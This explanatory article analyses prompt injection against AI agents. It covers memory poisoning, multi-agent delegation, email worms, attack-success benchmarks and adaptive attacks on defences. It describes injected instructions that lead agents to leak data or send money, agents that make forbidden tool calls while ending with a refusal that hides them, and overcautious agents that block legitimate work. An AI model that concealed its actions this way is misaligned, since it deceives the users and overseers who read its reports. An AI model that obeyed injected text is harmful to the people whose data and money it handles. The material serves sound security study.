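An agent can refuse to follow a planted rule and still leave it in place. Opus 4.7 refused the rule about the key in every session of this test, yet the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten trials. GPT-5.2 removed it in all ten, and GPT-5.5 in eight. When Opus found the credit card rule, it typically warned the user and asked whether to delete it. That is a reasonable way to treat a user's own files, but if the user ignores the warning, the rule stays and a more susceptible model may read it later.

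Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to get an agent to overwrite its memory files through an injection, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues got several models to store almost every false memory about behaviour. This is probably partly because they tested different systems. A memory tool exists to save facts from conversations, while coding agents seem to treat their instruction files as more privileged. Pulipaka and colleagues may also have had more success because they searched systematically for effective wordings, while Gadgil and colleagues made only an initial attempt.

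An attacker may be able to change a memory file without an injection. Gadgil and colleagues describe an attack by Cisco researchers in which a malicious npm package altered Claude Code's memory and settings and stayed active across projects and restarts. Anthropic has fixed that vulnerability. Users also copy instruction files from public repositories, which gives the people who wrote those files lasting influence over the agent.

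Some memory systems save only selected facts, but selection alone gives uneven protection against an attacker's text. *MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks relied on simplifying assumptions and fail against these systems. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a separate program that chose what to remember, and it still stored between 13.6% and 86.4% of the false memories about behaviour, depending on the model that answered the user. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) compared five memory systems over 155 sequences of sessions and found all of them susceptible, though the effects varied considerably.

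### When one agent trusts another

Suppose Alice's employer replaces her assistant with four agents. A reader agent opens mail and web pages, a file agent searches her documents, a sender writes emails, and a coordinator divides the work among them. This seems safer because the agent that reads strangers' text can neither open Alice's files nor send anything.

But the reader has to report what it finds. If the venue's page contains an instruction to attach Alice's contracts to the reply, the reader may report that the reply needs them. The coordinator then asks the file agent for the contracts and passes them to the sender. The system as a whole has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, even though no single agent has all three.

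By then the instruction no longer appears to come from a web page, because the coordinator received it from the reader and the sender received it from the coordinator, whose orders the sender normally follows. Chang and colleagues note that a system's policy may label a message from another agent as trusted or untrusted. If the coordinator trusts the reader's report, an attacker needs to influence only that report, but if the coordinator ignores it when choosing the next step, Alice loses much of the benefit of having a reader.

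Delegation extends the confused deputy problem across several agents. The sender can verify that the coordinator asked it to send a message, but not that Alice wanted the message sent. A password or digital signature between the agents would not help, because the request did come from the coordinator.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, demonstrated this kind of attack on several multi-agent frameworks. Hostile content, such as a web page, caused one agent to pass on misleading information, which led the system to direct another agent to run the attacker's code. With GPT-4o, attacks through web pages succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on which component coordinated the agents. Some attacks worked even though the individual agents resisted direct and indirect prompt injection.

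These rates are for older models and are weak evidence about current ones. The structural weakness remains wherever one agent's report can direct another agent with more authority. Testing each agent separately can miss this weakness, because the reader's report may be harmless on its own but act as a command once the coordinator receives it.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 often recognised a planted rule but left it in place. They warn that if agents share files, a subagent using a weaker model might later obey the rule.

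### Worms and the condition for spread

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an injection can spread as a worm by making an agent copy it into messages to other agents. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) developed the idea for email assistants in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They called their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

The researchers tested email assistants that stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages when they wrote replies. A hostile message made the model copy the injected text into its reply, and could also make it include private data or send spam. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply, and the text could take effect again when that assistant retrieved it. The researchers demonstrated the attack with Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, an open model that also accepts images.

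Copying is necessary for an outbreak but not sufficient. An injection spreads widely only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. A simple version for assistants is

R = n × p × d

where n is the number of new assistants that a compromised assistant reaches each day, p is the share of them that it compromises, and d is the number of days it keeps passing the injection on.

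Suppose a compromised assistant reaches ten others a day, compromises 2% of them and remains active for six days. Then R is 10 × 0.02 × 6 = 1.2. Starting from one assistant, the expected number of new cases is 1.2 in the first round, 1.44 in the second and about 38 in the twentieth. If users find and delete the injected text after four days, R falls to 0.8 and the expected total is five assistants, including the first.

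Memory therefore matters for spread as well as persistence, because it can increase d. An injection that disappears when the task ends has only a few chances to reach other agents, while one in an assistant's memory can spread through later messages, including those the user asks for. Having people approve outgoing mail could reduce n, if they notice the copied text.

The condition is about averages, so a particular outbreak can still die out. With R at 1.2, about two-thirds of outbreaks that start from a single assistant die out, if the number of others each assistant compromises follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent, random events). Growth also slows as fewer uncompromised assistants remain.

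An outbreak can grow within one group even when the average R is low. Suppose p is 1% across all assistants but 4% for one product. With the other numbers unchanged, R is 0.6 overall but 2.4 inside a company where everyone uses that product and mostly writes to colleagues.

Experiments with laboratory worms have not shown that R exceeds 1 for deployed assistants. Cohen and colleagues ran Morris II on assistants they had built themselves, in a closed environment. They showed that a model can copy an injection and that another assistant can receive it. We can't tell from this how many of Alice's contacts have an assistant that reads mail unprompted and sends replies without approval, or how many of those assistants would follow the same injection.

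The experiments also leave out much of what happens after an attack begins. A mail provider could start blocking messages that contain the copied text, and the company behind an assistant could update it for all users at once. Attackers could respond by varying the text, as long as each new version still made the next assistant copy it. It is unknown whether they could do this faster than providers could react.

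Real worms have already reached software made for agents, but by a more conventional route. PyPI's report on LiteLLM describes a cycle in which malicious packages steal developers' publishing credentials, which attackers then use to compromise more packages. In November 2025, a worm called Sha1-Hulud compromised an MCP server package from Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a database of malicious packages. The worm stole credentials through ordinary code, so it worked without a model following its instructions.

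## Why agents amplify the weakness: the argument step by step

Most agents will probably never encounter a worm, but an agent that reads email or web pages for long enough will read something hostile. The harm its owner should expect depends on four quantities, and the argument that agents are more dangerous than chatbots includes a claim about each.

### Four factors

Take one agent over a fixed period, such as Alice's assistant over a year. Let n be the number of hostile items it reads, p the chance that one such item hijacks it, and q the chance that nothing stops the action that follows. D is the average damage when the action goes through, which the agent's authority limits. Then

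expected loss = n × p × q × D

q covers only cases in which the agent was hijacked, and D covers only actions that nothing stopped. The formula treats every item as average. If items differ, the exact total is the sum of p × q × D for each item. This sum can exceed the formula's result because attackers prefer targets that combine weak checks with valuable data. Few owners could estimate n or D, so the formula is of little use for forecasting, but it helps show which factor a given claim about agents concerns.

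| Factor | Model in a chat window, without tools | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| n, hostile items read | Only what Alice pastes in | Any message, file or page that a task leads to |
| p, chance of a hijack per item | The model sees her question and the pasted text | The same model also sees tool descriptions and a long history |
| q, chance that nothing stops the action | Alice reads the answer and decides what to do | The harness executes the call at once |
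| D, damage per action | A wrong or misleading answer | Anything her mail and file permissions allow |

The amplification argument has one premise per factor. Compared with the same model in chat, an agent

1. reads more untrusted content,
2. resists that content less well,
3. acts with less checking, and
4. can do more damage, and do it faster.

Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in expected loss. Suppose an agent reads ten times as much hostile text as a chatbot, falls for it twice as often, goes unchecked three times as often and can do twenty times the damage. Its expected loss is then 1,200 times as high. If it resisted hostile text as well as the chatbot does, the ratio would still be 600, so the conclusion can hold even if one premise is false. But if any factor is close to zero, the expected loss is too, however large the others are.

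The premise about reading is hard to dispute. Alice's one request about the workshop led her assistant to a web page she had never heard of. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that deployed agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. The premise about less checking is true by construction wherever the harness executes calls without asking. Where it does ask, q depends on how carefully people review the calls.

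Having tools at all lets an agent do more damage. Speed adds to the damage, because harm often grows until someone notices, and an agent can make hundreds of calls before its user looks. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the user may not notice even then, because people tend to read only an agent's final answer, which a successful attack can keep free of any trace.

The remaining premise is that a model resists hostile text less well when it acts as an agent than when it chats. It is the only one of the four that needs experiments to settle.

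### How small chances add up

A low p can still make an eventual hijack likely. If each hostile item succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then each fails with probability 1 − p and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one hijack = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The 0.5% comes from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It was Claude Opus 4.5's success rate per attempt, the lowest of any model. Participants could read the whole conversation before they wrote their injection, which pushes the figure above what most real attacks would achieve. But an attack usually counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it, which pushes the figure down. The more robust models took the harmful action, concealed or not, in about 1% to 3% of attempts. At 2%, the chance of at least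 one hijack in 200 items is 98%.

The number n counts only hostile items. If one in every 1,000 items that Alice's assistant reads is hostile, and it reads 500 items a day, it takes 400 days to read 200 hostile ones. An assistant whose address is published on a popular website might read that many in a week.

When p is small, the chance that at least one attack succeeds depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. Making the model ten times as resistant (p = 0.05%) lowers that chance from 63% to 9.5%, but it returns to 63% if the agent reads ten times as many hostile items.

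The 63% chance of at least one hijack is the better measure of Alice's risk if the first thief takes everything worth taking, because later hijacks do no further harm. If each hijack does new harm, such as another fraudulent payment, the expected number of hijacks matters more. That number is n × p, which is exactly one in this example.

### When attacks are not independent

The calculation assumes that each item succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is a poor assumption when many items come from the same attacker, or when many copies of one model read the same text. Without it, if each of 200 items has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one hijack could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%.

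| How the 200 items are related | Chance of at least one hijack | Expected number of hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one text, which works every time or never | 0.5% | 1 |
| One campaign, with a 10% chance of using a template that works 5% of the time and otherwise no chance of success | 10% | 1 |
| Independent attempts | 63% | 1 |
| A set of texts so varied that exactly one is sure to work | 100% | 1 |

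The last column does not change, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent. The expected-loss formula therefore still holds, provided that p is the right average and the damage from separate hijacks adds up. Dependence between the events does change how the loss is distributed.

Suppose 200 employees of one company use the same assistant, and each receives one hostile email. If the assistants are identical copies, the attacker has a 1 in 200 chance of controlling all of them and otherwise controls none. The expected number of hijacks is still one, as it would be if each assistant had an independent 1 in 200 chance of being hijacked, but a company that could absorb one incident might not survive 200 at once.

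The competition shows that attacks on different models and tasks are far from independent. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, which framed the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. Participants could see an approach succeed on one model and adapt it for others, which may have inflated these figures, though real attackers can do the same.

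For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked against a model once worked against it a second time. With a p of 50% instead of 0.5%, an attacker who reuses such a text has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three emails.

So 63% is too high for an attacker who sends the same untested text 200 times, and much too low for one who has tested in private. In the second case, the number of attempts that reach Alice matters less than the number of private tests the attacker could run beforehand.

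### The same model in chat and as an agent

Researchers have tested the premise about resistance mostly with harmful requests from users, because the same request can easily be put to a chatbot and to an agent. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 harmful tasks, each written in one form for chat and another for a browser agent. In one task, the chat model had to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser agent had to write the email to a named person in a webmail page. Most of the tasks ran on synthetic websites so that nothing reached the public.

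GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The gap varied widely between models. Refusals declined least for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, whose agents attempted only 11% and 10% of the tasks.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether agents are more compliant because their contexts are much longer than a typical chat. They put about 25,000 tokens of a Wikipedia page in front of the chat requests, and only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant. They also found runs in which the agent wrote that it could not help and then carried on with the task.

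In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by turning GPT-4o into a web agent one component at a time. They tested each version on ten harmful requests, running each request three times.

| Version | Clear refusals | Harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | no browser |
| User's goal also placed in the system prompt | 93.3% | no browser |
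| Model also chooses one action at a time | 73.3% | no browser |
| Model also sees its past actions and the pages (the full web agent) | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| The full web agent on real websites instead of mock-ups | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Choosing one action at a time had a larger effect than planning the whole sequence in advance, perhaps because each step looks harmless on its own. The agent's software also reworded the user's goal before the model saw it. When Chiang and colleagues switched off the rewording, clear refusals rose by 13.3 percentage points, so it had probably made some requests sound milder. A list of permitted browser actions made no difference as long as the goal stayed out of the system prompt.

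The overall drop from 100% to 53.3% is too large to dismiss, but the ranking of the components is much less certain. Each version had only 30 trials, so a difference of 6.7 points is two trials, and the effect of a component may depend on which others were already in place.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar result, in which putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the success rate of jailbreaks by 1.6 on average. These results are old for the field, since developers have replaced GPT-4o several times.

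### Replications from 2026

Later experiments show the same gap, though its size varies widely. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison because it kept the model and the wording of each request fixed and changed only the surrounding input. Adding an agent's role description, tool instructions and tool descriptions cut Llama 3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 58% to 3%.

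Pan and colleagues then examined three small open models to see which part of the input was responsible. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and moving the activations along it can induce or suppress refusals. The team measured how well this direction separated the two kinds of request, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama, the score fell from 0.927 in chat to 0.740 with the full agent input.

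The format of the tool descriptions mattered more than their content. Harnesses normally supply them as JSON, a structured data format. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised the score to 0.885, while keeping the JSON but replacing the words with nonsense left it at 0.776. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use has led models to associate JSON with taking action, which would weaken refusal.

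*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five open models on requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. It measured how often each model, once given tools, made an unsafe tool call on requests it had refused in chat. The rate ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. It did not follow model size, since the largest model, Llama 3.1-70B, had a rate of 23%.

Prompt wording may explain part of this gap, because only the tool-setting prompts named specific tools. Command R's good result is also less impressive than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

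Large commercial models show a gap too. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. The rate at which they failed to refuse rose for every model when it used tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them. That increase is far smaller than GPT-4o's, from 12% to 74%, but the tests are too different to compare directly.

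Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared what models said with what they did in the same run. All six frontier models they tested sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then ended with a refusal. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised. A user who read only the final message would have thought nothing had happened. One possible explanation, from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), is that safety training mainly shapes what a model writes and has less effect on which tools it calls.

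These comparisons test whether a model refuses a harmful request from its own user. Ignoring an instruction injected by a third party is a different ability, because that instruction may not ask for anything the model would normally refuse. None of the comparisons tests the same injection on the same model both in chat and as an agent.

Some evidence suggests that resistance to injection also depends on the setting. *TRACER* (2026) presented injections in different framings, for example as retrieved documents. Changing only the framing changed the success rate by 22 to 25 percentage points in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A chat test is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave when the text arrives through a tool. But this doesn't establish that models are always more vulnerable in the agent setting. The premise about resistance is well supported for harmful requests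 but only plausible for injections.

### Likelihood and damage

Multiplying the first three factors gives the expected number of harmful actions, and D is the damage each one does. The claim that agents are riskier than chatbots may mean that they take more harmful actions or that each action does more damage, and the evidence for these is quite different. If Alice gives her assistant access to her bank account, a hijack may be no more likely, but it can do more damage because the assistant can now lose her money. The greater damage is clear without an experiment, and the experiments on refusals concern only likelihood.

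In the last row of Chiang and colleagues' results, the agent clearly refused only 10% of the time on real websites, down from 53.3% on the mock-ups. It also completed the harmful task less often, in 3.3% of trials instead of 33.3%, because real pages were too complicated for it. Real websites therefore made the agent look more dangerous by its refusal rate but less dangerous by its completion rate.

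Checks can likewise change q without changing p. Cartagena and Teixeira ran some of their tests with fixed rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool outputs. The rules reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. For Alice, a blocked attempt is nearly as good as no attempt, but if the attacker finds an action that the rules miss, only the model's resistance protects her.

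### Better models and second looks

Some newer models resist injection better, which lowers p, but a newer or larger model isn't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, attackers hijacked GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. A small model may be hijacked less often because it can't complete the attacker's task, and that protection disappears as models improve.

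Resisting attacks can also make an agent much less useful. *AgentBoundary* (2026) separately varied, within the same workflows, whether an action looked risky and whether the agent was authorised to take it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky.

The loss of usefulness can be even clearer in small models. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training cut Qwen3-4B's score on a test of multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%. If an assistant keeps refusing legitimate work, its owner has a good reason to switch to one that resists less, and then the first assistant's low p no longer protects them.

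An agent could also inspect what it reads before it acts, but agents do not reliably do this unprompted. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked nine open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters in a simulated banking task and hijacked them in 82% to 100% of cases. Between 89% and 100% of the hijacked agents complied immediately, and fewer than 9% objected first. Their outputs did show signs of unusual uncertainty, which a separate detector could use.

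Developers can build the inspection in. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained three small models to plan, check the plan for safety and then act or refuse. This reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% without making the models worse at harmless tasks. Pan and colleagues added a separate safety check in which the model saw the tool descriptions as plain text, and the average success rate of injections fell from 25.6% to 2.5%.

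These are large improvements, but the inspector is still a language model, and it reads the attacker's text too. How much it helps depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the agent. Suppose the agent falls for 0.5% of attacks and the inspector misses 10%. If the two failures are independent, only 0.05% of attacks get through. If the inspector misses every attack that fools the agent, the rate stays at 0.5%. When the same model does both jobs, the rate is likely to be somewhere in between.

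### Phished clerks and agents with little authority

Companies already accept that some staff fall for fraudulent emails, so it may seem unfair to hold agents to a higher standard. This objection has force if a company is choosing between an agent and a person for the same job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 200 clerks has a 5% chance of believing a fraudulent letter, and each of 200 copies of an agent has a 0.5% chance. On average, the attacker deceives ten clerks but only one agent. A company that cared only about p should choose the agents.

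The other factors may reverse this. An agent that handles more mail than the clerks did has a larger n. It can also act within seconds at any hour, which leaves colleagues less time to intervene. And identical copies tend to fail together, so the chance that one letter deceives all 200 agents could be as high as 0.5%, while the chance that it deceives all 200 clerks is practically zero.

The objection also doesn't address the amplification argument, which compares an agent with a chatbot. That argument would hold even if both were safer than people.

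Many agents have very little authority, and for them the argument gives no cause for alarm. If an agent only looks up train times, n may be large and p high, but D is only a missed train. But it can be hard to know whether an agent's authority really is small. Few people would have listed access to the image domain that EchoLeak used among Copilot's powers. And if a more powerful agent trusts a harmless one's reports, D depends on the more powerful agent's permissions.

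### Does greater capability raise or lower the risk?

The answer differs by factor. For p, capability appears to matter less than training. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates against 13 models with the models' scores on a difficult science test. They found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31), which could easily be chance with so few models. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, and attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

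The evidence on model size is similarly mixed. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), injections succeeded on 47.0% of prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model and 42.5% with a compressed 14-billion-parameter one. The rate was 27.1% for Llama 3.1-8B, which is about the same size as the smaller Qwen model. *TRACER* found that the framing of an injection had less effect on a larger model, and that training removed this effect more easily.

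Greater capability could make agents more or less vulnerable to injection. *CoDeL* (2026) conjectures that larger models might notice sooner when a task is drifting from its original purpose, but might also be more likely to obey a plausible injection because they are better at following instructions. Its experiments used only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

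Capability also affects what a hijacked agent can accomplish. Chiang and colleagues' agent rarely completed a harmful task on real websites because it could not navigate them, but a modern browser agent can. If an injection gets an agent to search Alice's files for anything valuable, a clumsy agent may return the parking rules, while a skilled one finds the contracts. With the same permissions, greater skill brings the actual damage closer to the maximum those permissions allow.

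The largest effects probably come from people's reactions to a better model. Zhu and Cai distinguish three ways an agent can improve. It can choose better actions or gain access to more tools, or the system around it can get better at authorising, verifying and undoing its actions. They find that researchers and companies document the first two more often than the third.

In terms of expected loss, better choices may lower p, while more tools raise D and often n. Only the third kind of improvement reliably lowers q. Longer tasks add to the problem because an agent that works alone for a day reads more and has fewer people watching it. Zhu and Cai warn that success on long benchmark tasks is not evidence that an agent can safely be left unattended for that long.

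Suppose a new model cuts p to a tenth of its old value. Alice is impressed, so she lets it handle five times as much mail. She also gives it access to her bank account, which makes the average damage four times as large. Her expected loss doubles, because 5 × 4 ÷ 10 = 2. If she had kept the old mail volume and permissions, it would have fallen by 90%.

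## How often attacks succeed, and what training achieves

Researchers measure an agent's resistance by attacking it and counting how often they succeed. Published success rates for recent agents range from zero to above 90%. Models differ, but much of this spread comes from what the researchers counted and how hard they tried.

### AgentDojo and its scores

Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office workspace, Slack messaging account, travel service and bank, each with working tools and invented data. For each test, researchers pair a user task with an attacker's goal and plant an injection in data that the agent will read during the task. In the banking part, for example, a user might ask the agent to check recent payments, while the note on one payment contains an instruction to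 transfer money to the attacker. Zhu and colleagues attacked nine open models in this part, combining 16 user tasks with nine attacker's goals to make 144 pairs.

When a run ends, software checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it reached the attacker's goal. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use these checks to calculate three scores:

- The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent reaches the attacker's goal.
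- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it completes the user's task.
- Benign utility is the share of runs without an attack in which it completes the user's task.

An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, for example by paying the user's bill and also sending money to a thief, so both success rates can be high. In one test, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model using a defence called SecOPD completed the user's task in 92.5% of attacked runs and the attacker's in 30%.

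An attack success rate means little without the other two scores, since an agent that refuses all work has a rate of zero. He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a classifier that scans tool outputs for injections, on the small model Qwen3-4B. Against attacks that imitate the markers between speakers, PromptGuard cut the success rate from 46.2% to 0.2%. But the agent then completed only 16.2% of the users' tasks, down from 31.9%, because PromptGuard discards the whole of any output it flags. In Alice's case, it would discard the line about parking along with the hostile sentence. This loss does not show up in benign utility, since without an attack the agent completed 63.9% of its tasks with PromptGuard and 61.9% without it.

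### One attempt or many

A success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per task. The per-task rate counts a task as broken if any attempt on it works, so it rises as attackers keep trying. When Guo and colleagues paid people to attack their model, the testers succeeded in about 0.4% of attempts but broke 11.7% of the tasks.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for one model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last column below shows rates calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming every attempt has the same, independent chance of success.

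| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The reported rate rises much more slowly because some targets are harder to break than others. Attackers break the easy ones within a few attempts, so further attempts are mostly against the harder ones. The 4.7% is therefore an average over targets that vary widely in difficulty, and an attacker who can choose a target will succeed more often than that.

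The same model's rate in Gray Swan's public competition was 0.5%, the figure used in the previous section's calculation. The benchmark consisted of what The Decoder calls "very strong" attacks, while the competition counted every attempt, including participants' first guesses, and required the agent to hide what it had done. Those differences probably explain most of the ninefold gap.

### From the 2025 competition to current models

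Gray Swan held its first large competition for attacking agents in March and April 2025, hosted by the UK AI Security Institute. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model violated its own policies at least once. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the results are now mainly evidence that a large crowd could break any agent of that time.

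The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, was smaller. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts over three weeks, of which 8,648, or about 3.2%, succeeded. This competition counted only attacks that the agent also concealed from its user, so the similar averages do not show that agents had stopped improving.

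By July 2026 the best models resisted attacks considerably better. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, only slightly better than the older GPT-5.5 at 20.8%.

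Opus 4.8 looks much weaker in a different test. Its system card, the developer's report of the model's test results, lists injection results separately for each kind of product the model runs in. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.8 worked as a coding agent, an automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, which Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced to 2.09%. The article's headline figure for Anthropic's browser agent is 31% before safeguards. A single rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to a product built on it, and Alice would want the figure for an office assistant with her tools.

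Another difficulty is that an attack may fail only because the attacker was unskilled. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the attackers, which are commercial and open-source services that look for weaknesses automatically. The benchmark contains ten real open-source agent applications and 46 attack scenarios. A separate program checks the application's records to see whether a secret actually reached someone who should not have it.

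So far they have published two trials, both with a service called Promptfoo. In the first, Promptfoo had ten messages to get a coding agent to reveal a password-like key, and failed. In the second, it posed as an ordinary employee and tried to get figures from a confidential memo about a takeover. The company's assistant refused at first. After Promptfoo claimed to have a manager's approval, the assistant obtained the figures from a more privileged agent and posted them in a group chat. The attack took five messages.

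Two trials are too few to establish a success rate, and the agents ran on GLM models, not models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But stopping the second trial after the first refusal would have given a misleading result. Zhou and colleagues say that a negative result shows only that the service did not succeed at the attack under the tested conditions.

Coding agents also did very badly in a July 2026 study by Singh, Yang and Chen, which Vaughan (2026) summarises in *IssueTrojanBench*. The researchers gave malicious issues (written requests for changes to a program) to Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. Overall, 66.5% of the issues got past every safeguard, and for Codex Desktop the figure was 79.2%. When a product did block an issue, it was always because the model refused, not because the software around it intervened.

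Those rates are so high partly because the issue was the agent's assignment. An agent can ignore a command it finds in a web page and continue its task, but if it ignores the issue, it has no task. The README that a user tells an agent to follow is a similar case. The 696 issues were variants of only six originals, so the study tested much less variety than its size suggests.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

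Most developers have tested their defences against a fixed set of known attacks. In such a static test, nobody changes the attacks in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, to stop jailbreaks.

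All their attacks repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. The researchers did this in four ways:

- A gradient attack calculates from the model's internal numbers which changes to the text would help. It was the least reliable method.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
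- A search attack keeps the most successful texts and has a language model produce variations on them.
- In a public competition, more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed. They checked the attacks scored as successful by hand, since an automated attacker can learn to fool the scoring software instead of the agent.

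| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the context with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted content | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
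| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

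The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' own runs of the static attacks, the rates for spotlighting and sandwiching were as low as 1%.

Sandwiching failed in a typical way. It reminds the model of the user's task, so the search attack produced texts that presented the attacker's task as a step the user's task required. The reminder then did nothing to discourage the model from carrying out that step. Other researchers' tests of sandwiching also show that a defense's result on one set of attacks is a poor guide to its result on another. In tests by He and colleagues, sandwiching roughly halved the average success rate of five static attacks on Qwen3-4B, from 33.3% to 17.1%. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, attacks on the larger Qwen3-14B succeeded about one percentage point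 more often with sandwiching than without it.

The twelve results show that determined attackers can break these defences, but not how much effort and computing power that takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, when testing detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who writes to Alice would not see that score, but could subscribe to the same product and practise there. The people in the competition also succeeded with limited feedback. On a subset of the tests, they collectively broke all of the scenarios, while the search attack broke 69%.

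### Detectors and false alarms

Four of the twelve defences are detectors, usually small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known injections. A detector reads each incoming text, or sometimes the agent's output, and blocks whatever it classifies as hostile. Developers like detectors because they can add one without changing the agent's model.

A detector can miss an attack or block something harmless, and making it stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. If Alice's assistant reads 500 items a day, the detector blocks about five legitimate messages or pages daily. If one item in 1,000 is hostile, a real attack arrives about every other day, so Alice would see about ten false alarms for each attack and would probably soon ignore the warnings.

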